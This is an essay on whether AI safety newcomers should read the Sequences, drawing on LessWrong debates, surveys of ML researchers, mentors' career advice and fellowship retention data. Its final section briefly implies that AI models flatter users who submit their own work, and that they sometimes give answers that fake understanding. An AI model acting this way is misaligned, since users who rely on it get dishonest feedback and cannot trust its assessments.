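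Someone replied that explaining things is fine when newcomers are few but becomes impractical when they threaten to outnumber everyone else. Portia later apologised for her tone and repeated the main point, that each side calls the other's gatekeeping elitist but defends its own as a matter of quality.

The moderators did try to leave room for dissent. Their draft explanation for rejected users recommends criticising the reasons people hold a common view as well as the view itself, and promises not to reject posts for disagreement alone. One moderator conceded that, to someone who has come to dispute a single point, the rule looks at first like a Gish gallop, the debating trick of making more arguments than an opponent can answer, but added, "Alas, that's just how it is." Some members want more filtering. In the discussion of *[Feedback please] New User's Guide to LessWrong*, a commenter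 thought that people who recoil from the community's stranger ideas wouldn't have fitted in anyway, and that it was better for them to find out quickly.

Moderators can easily confuse filtering for good arguments with filtering for agreement, because they tend to see the rejection of an argument they find convincing as a reasoning mistake. A test of understanding wouldn't fix this. When one user tried to build an automatic quiz on the Sequences, another predicted that it would mostly measure whether people could guess the right phrases.

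The rule seems strangest when applied to technical work. LessWrong also runs the Alignment Forum, a more selective site whose posts appear automatically on LessWrong. One commenter thought it weird to expect people to read the Sequences before posting there about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A member of the site's team replied that interpretability in particular benefits from a good grasp of probability, causality and the philosophy of science, which standard machine-learning training doesn't provide. They added that it didn't matter whether someone learned this from the Sequences or elsewhere.

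That seems right, and it leaves little reason to require any particular text. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so keep reinventing existing methods. Someone with a spare week before starting on interpretability would probably avoid more wasted work by reading papers from those venues than by reading the Sequences.

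### Does it put machine-learning researchers off?

If the norm keeps capable researchers out of AI safety, that could easily outweigh whatever it does for the people who follow it. The nearest thing to an experiment is a pilot study from December 2022, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* Gates and Burns (2022) gave randomly selected authors from three leading machine-learning conferences about three and a half hours of introductory material. Between 28 and 30 people rated each of eight pieces from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The combined ranking is below, with each piece's place in the schedule. Bowman and Russell shared the first slot.

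| Rank | Piece | Slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, first posts of *More is Different for AI* | 2 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, talk on researchers' views of AI | 6 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with AI safety | 1 |
| 4 | John Schulman, on frequent arguments about alignment | 7 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, talk on current alignment work | 5 |
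| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard with deep learning | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 3 |

Researchers tended to prefer technical pieces written by and for people like themselves. In their written answers, they asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction. The Sequences seem to fit these preferences poorly, since they are philosophical, report no experiments on AI systems, and come from a writer outside academic machine learning.

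But none of the eight pieces came from the Sequences, so the study doesn't show how these researchers would have rated, for example, the probability argument in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Everyone read the same material in the same order, and reading Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe early on may have affected the ratings of later pieces. The authors' names were visible, which would have helped a well-known professor and perhaps also Gates, who ran the study and whose own talk came second. The gaps between adjacent pieces in the ranking are also small. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and a commenter's rough calculation found that a difference of that size would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

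Liking a piece also doesn't mean being moved by it, and the study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or their work. Another commenter pointed out that the two lowest-ranked pieces were probably the most direct about existential risk. Researchers may have preferred the gentler pieces because they were less demanding.

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, reached similar conclusions in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), which draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, most of them with other doctoral students and many at poster sessions. People were more open to the subject than he had expected. They lost interest when he began with human extinction but became more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a neural network. They tended to take papers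 seriously, even without peer review, but not blog posts.

Hobbhahn found in his conversations that detailed arguments like Cotra's were usually well received, whereas Cotra's piece ranked seventh of eight in Gates and Burns's pilot study. Perhaps it helps to have someone there to answer questions. He also says these conversations rarely changed what anyone did. Even academics who agreed that the problem was serious knew they had to publish and that working on safety could damage their careers. With those incentives, a better reading list might not have recruited many of them.

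The Transformer article gives a harsher picture of how the community looks from outside. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics' suspicion to what you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, a professor in Montreal who works on AI safety, wrote on LessWrong that some claims there lead established researchers to conclude that the site's members are very confident and know very little. But the article also reports that many of today's most prominent alignment researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with their decision to join the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. Even if the essays put some people off, the field isn't short of applicants, though it may be short of particular kinds of people.

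None of this is evidence about the reading norm. *Why don’t most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong?* comes closest. It is a post by an academic philosopher whose girlfriend had just returned from a major machine-learning conference, where nobody had mentioned LessWrong or Yudkowsky. Researchers the philosopher had spoken to elsewhere couldn't see how Yudkowsky's approach would work in mathematics or code, and many felt it wasn't rigorous enough even to disprove. These reports are second-hand, but they suggest that the norm isn't the cause, since people who have never heard of LessWrong can't have been put off by its reading advice, and the others were objecting to the ideas.

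In *Issue with AI alignment*, a newcomer whose post LessWrong had rejected complained that the forum was losing diversity of opinion and wondered how many others had been rejected. The complaint was about rejection and came from one person, who may have had no background in machine learning. When the moderators began warning first-time posters that they might reject posts for mistakes covered in the Sequences, one moderator worried that the notice would mainly discourage conscientious people, whose posts were more likely to be good. After a week, the number of people submitting had not obviously fallen.

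No machine-learning researcher seems to have said publicly that they stayed out of AI safety because someone told them to read the Sequences. Such people would be hard to find, since those who decide against a field seldom post on its forum to explain why. It would be easier to repeat the Gates and Burns study with a few essays from the Highlights added, the authors' names removed and the order shuffled.

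## Going straight to machine learning and mathematics, 2018 to 2026

Someone who skips the Sequences can spend the time learning the technical work. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, recommended roughly this in *AGI safety career advice* (2023). He thought first-year university mathematics was enough to begin deep learning research, that coding skill mattered much more, and that people could pick up many alignment concepts as they went along. He wanted every alignment researcher to learn those concepts eventually, but he thought most people who had already chosen the career and weren't yet machine-learning researchers should get good at experiments first.

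### Learning by experiment

In his career *FAQ*, Shah (2021) distinguishes research leads, who set the direction, from research helpers, who carry out the projects. Leads usually have a doctorate in AI or something similar, though Shah knew of several who didn't. Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide to technical alignment careers drew partly on this advice. If the Sequences mainly teach people to judge which arguments and problems deserve attention, new helpers can probably do without them for longer than new leads can.

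Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, places less value on doctorates. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, he called it "completely false" that you need to finish one. He sees a PhD programme as a place to gain skills, and thinks students should leave if something better comes along.

Nanda's plan for beginners in mechanistic interpretability, which he last revised in September 2025, assumes some Python and basic machine learning. It has three stages:

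1. Spend at most a month on the basics. Build a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and learn the main techniques well enough to code them.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong.
3. Move on to sprints of a week or two, choose the questions more carefully, and start writing up the results.

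One early exercise gives an idea of the work. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The student collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, records the activations at a middle layer of the network, and calculates

v = (average activation on happy prompts) − (average activation on sad prompts)

The student then adds v to the activations while the model responds to other prompts, and has a second model rate how happy the responses sound. If the ratings go up, v probably has something to do with happiness. A careful student would also try a random vector of the same size, in case any large disturbance changes the tone.

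Nanda warns that a hypothesis can feel convincing and still be false, and tells students to look for experiments that could prove them wrong. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* teaches a similar lesson, but a student running experiments may find out the same afternoon that a guess was bad. Choosing good problems takes much longer to learn, because it can take months to discover that a problem wasn't worth the effort. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about choosing problems at first, and to get one from a mentor or extend an existing paper.

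Nanda also selects people this way. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, he asked applicants in 2025 to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem and send him a write-up. That is less than a third of the time it takes to read the Sequences ebook. About 32 applicants would get five paid weeks of exploration, and about eight of those would go on to 12 weeks of research under his supervision.

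### Learning theory

John Wentworth left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant for alignment research about a year later. His guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), is for people who already have roughly graduate-level technical knowledge, with or without the degree. He tells them to skim the existing approaches, so they know what has failed and can explain their own ideas in familiar terms, and then to answer two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them?

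Wentworth thinks newcomers do best by combining kinds of knowledge that others in the field lack, as he did with systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He advises them to post their reasoning on LessWrong with plenty of examples, revise it after criticism, and apply for a grant.

Wentworth puts the Sequences last in his suggested reading. He warns that people who haven't read them risk making mistakes that will be very confusing to themselves but obvious to those who have. But he writes, "I wouldn't quite say they're required reading", especially for technical people who already know something of the alignment discussions. He adds that many people would be somewhat surprised if someone doing this research hadn't read them.

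His own advice relies on the essays more than this suggests. He begins the part on choosing a research strategy with Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line*, which argues that once you have settled on a conclusion, nothing you say in its defence makes it more correct. He also hopes to recruit postgraduates and lecturers who read the Sequences ten years earlier and have since gained technical skills.

A 50-year-old independent alignment researcher wrote in reply to the guide that he had never read the Sequences and did not plan to. The only piece of Yudkowsky's writing he thought everyone should read was the one on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. His case shows that someone can do alignment research without having read the Sequences, even in the part of the field closest to Yudkowsky.

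Another commenter took up alignment as a hobby in 2019, hoping only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas turned out to be bad. He blogged about different ones for about a year, then applied for a grant. He didn't get it, but another funder saw the application and paid him a few months later. Theorists depend on other people to correct them, which can take a year, so the case for learning to check your own reasoning is stronger in theoretical work than in experimental work.

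### What beginners read now

The Alignment Forum recommends four series of posts to beginners. It also calls these "sequences", though none is by Yudkowsky. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote one about agents that are part of the world they reason about. The others are by Paul Christiano, Shah and Ngo. One reader who took the list literally in late 2021 found the MIRI series a confusing introduction but came to appreciate it later. Another pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability.

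MATS, the mentoring programme, asks applicants for their background, some short answers and two referees. For autumn 2026 it also invited technical researchers with no machine-learning experience to apply if they could show strong reasoning. So MATS looks for people who reason well, but doesn't require them to have learned it from any particular book.

In April 2026 a blogger published a personal list, *If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training*, partly to fill gaps in the usual ones. The blogger found training in how to avoid fooling yourself "painfully lacking", and recommended Carl Sagan's *The Demon-Haunted World* or else something by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Philip Tetlock or Richard Feynman. Nothing on the list comes from the Sequences, though the blogger counts Yudkowsky's much later *A List of Lethalities* among the classics.

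Yudkowsky and Soares published a newer introduction to the AI argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters* describes the book as a distillation of decades of their research on why superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Sceptics no longer have to go through hundreds of posts to find the argument, as they did with *Value is Fragile*. A newcomer who wants to know why Yudkowsky is worried should read this book first, so the main reason to start with the Sequences is now to learn general reasoning.

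### How many people stay in the field

In 2022 BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offered 342 people places on an alignment course whose curriculum Ngo had designed. BlueDot estimates from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. It later searched for their online profiles, surveyed them in January 2024, and found that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full-time.

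Of the 105 newcomers, 85 already wanted to work in the field when they applied. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot credits the course with bringing them in, though elsewhere it says only that "most of the 20" would not otherwise be there. The whole course cost about £150,000, which is roughly £440 per student, or £7,500 for each of the 20. That seems cheap if BlueDot is right about them, but ChatGPT came out late that year and brought many people into the field who had never taken a course.

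BlueDot admits that in 2022 it had no idea who was doing the readings or attending each session. Even if the course deserves credit for all 20, we can't tell whether the readings, the discussions or the contacts were responsible.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, close to MATS's own figure for its alumni. Clay describes the result as a rough indication. He produced it quickly with AI tools and his own judgement, without formally defining what counts as working in AI safety. The sample includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field may be less likely to do. He also estimated that about 30 people were at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

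Fellowships are also very selective. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, and the Longterm Wiki puts the cohort at 120, so about one applicant in 18 got in. People who get in would often have done well without the fellowship. The same selection effect weakened CFAR's count of its alumni.

These figures show that people can enter the field through courses and projects, and that many of them stay. But neither BlueDot nor Clay recorded who had read the Sequences, so the figures can't show whether this route works better than reading them first. If half of Clay's alumni had read them, an overall figure of 80% could mean that 80% of each group stayed, or that 90% of the readers and 70% of the others did, or the reverse. Staying in the field is also a poor measure of research quality.

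### Working on the wrong problem

The main worry about the direct route is that people will work on whatever they can already do. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (Akash and Thomas Larsen, 2022) describes newcomers who spend months improving at machine learning without knowing which safety problem they want to apply it to. Others take over a senior researcher's project but never ask how it would help with alignment as a whole.

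Akash and Larsen think people also spend too long on mathematics, for example by trying to finish all of MIRI's recommended courses or everything in Wentworth's study guide. They recommend learning linear algebra, differential calculus, probability and basic machine learning very well, and learning the rest when a problem requires it. Larsen seems to have learned this from experience. In a testimonial for MATS, he says that without the programme he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty, "because I liked math".

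Akash claims that newcomers can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. One reader objected that many of the field's best contributors have doctorates, and that we don't know whether understanding current research is enough, since nobody has come close to solving alignment. This is a fair objection to any quick route, including one that begins with a week of the Sequences.

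In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers made a significant mistake when they tried to fit their ideas into the concepts of mainstream machine learning. In those concepts, an AI's goal was the reward function its programmers gave it, so even giving an AI an instruction in English didn't make much sense. Ngo says that one of his own papers mainly aimed to explain alignment in these terms, and he now values that paper much less. If he is right, a newcomer who learns only standard machine learning may learn to overlook the most important questions.

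Ngo grants that machine-learning researchers make alignment researchers more precise and better acquainted with earlier work. He also thinks the translation may have been worthwhile in at least one case, Owain Evans's experiments on how models use facts from their training that don't appear in the prompt. Ngo admires an approach that explains models through the characters they play, but one commenter, leogao, called it "unfalsifiable just so stories", a problem that experiments guard well against.

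Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) makes a more serious charge, that alignment researchers at the leading companies ended up speeding up AI development. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Another is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the web. As Ngo remembers it, the project's leader defended it as alignment work because a model that can look things up should be more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

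Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this, because OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a model more than 100 times its size trained without human feedback. He isn't sure that faster progress has been bad for the world, but he is bothered that researchers set out to put safety ahead of capabilities and, in his view, did the opposite.

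Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010, so familiarity with the site evidently didn't prevent this. Ngo puts much of the blame on the pull of money and prestige and on fear of criticising powerful companies. He now works on agent foundations, partly because he thinks it could help align ordinary neural networks. One early contributor to that field replied that the work is great fun but has little to do with the AIs companies are building now.

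A former data scientist who had spent about 75 hours getting into alignment also saw a danger in choosing a project because it suits your skills. He suggested reading the Sequences while learning machine learning, so that newcomers don't have to decide which to do first.

### When AI writes the code

In 2025 Nanda noticed that one group of his MATS students was much better than the group six months earlier, and he thought better AI models explained a good part of the difference. He considers it a mistake not to use these models as a core part of coding. In his experience they often outperform novices but struggle to outperform experts, so beginners gain the most from them and are also the least able to tell when an answer is wrong. He suggests that his students tell the model someone else wrote their explanation of a technique when they want honest feedback on it.

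AI also helps with theory. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), from a MATS project that Ngo mentored, acknowledges "substantial AI assistance" with its mathematics. If models can do much of the coding and algebra, researchers will probably spend more time choosing questions and checking answers. That makes judgement more valuable, but someone who can't follow the code or the proof will have trouble checking it.

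MATS tests applicants for experimental work on coding and research taste. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by an applicant for autumn 2026, describes the two tests, which took about an hour and a half each. The coding test is called the "applied AI assessment". The applicant didn't think it was possible to prepare much for either test.

The blogger with the April 2026 reading list suggests that newcomers practise checking a model's work by using a leading model for about 20 hours on real tasks they care about, and logging every answer that surprises them or seems to fake understanding. This takes half as long as reading the Sequences, and it also teaches them something about AI.
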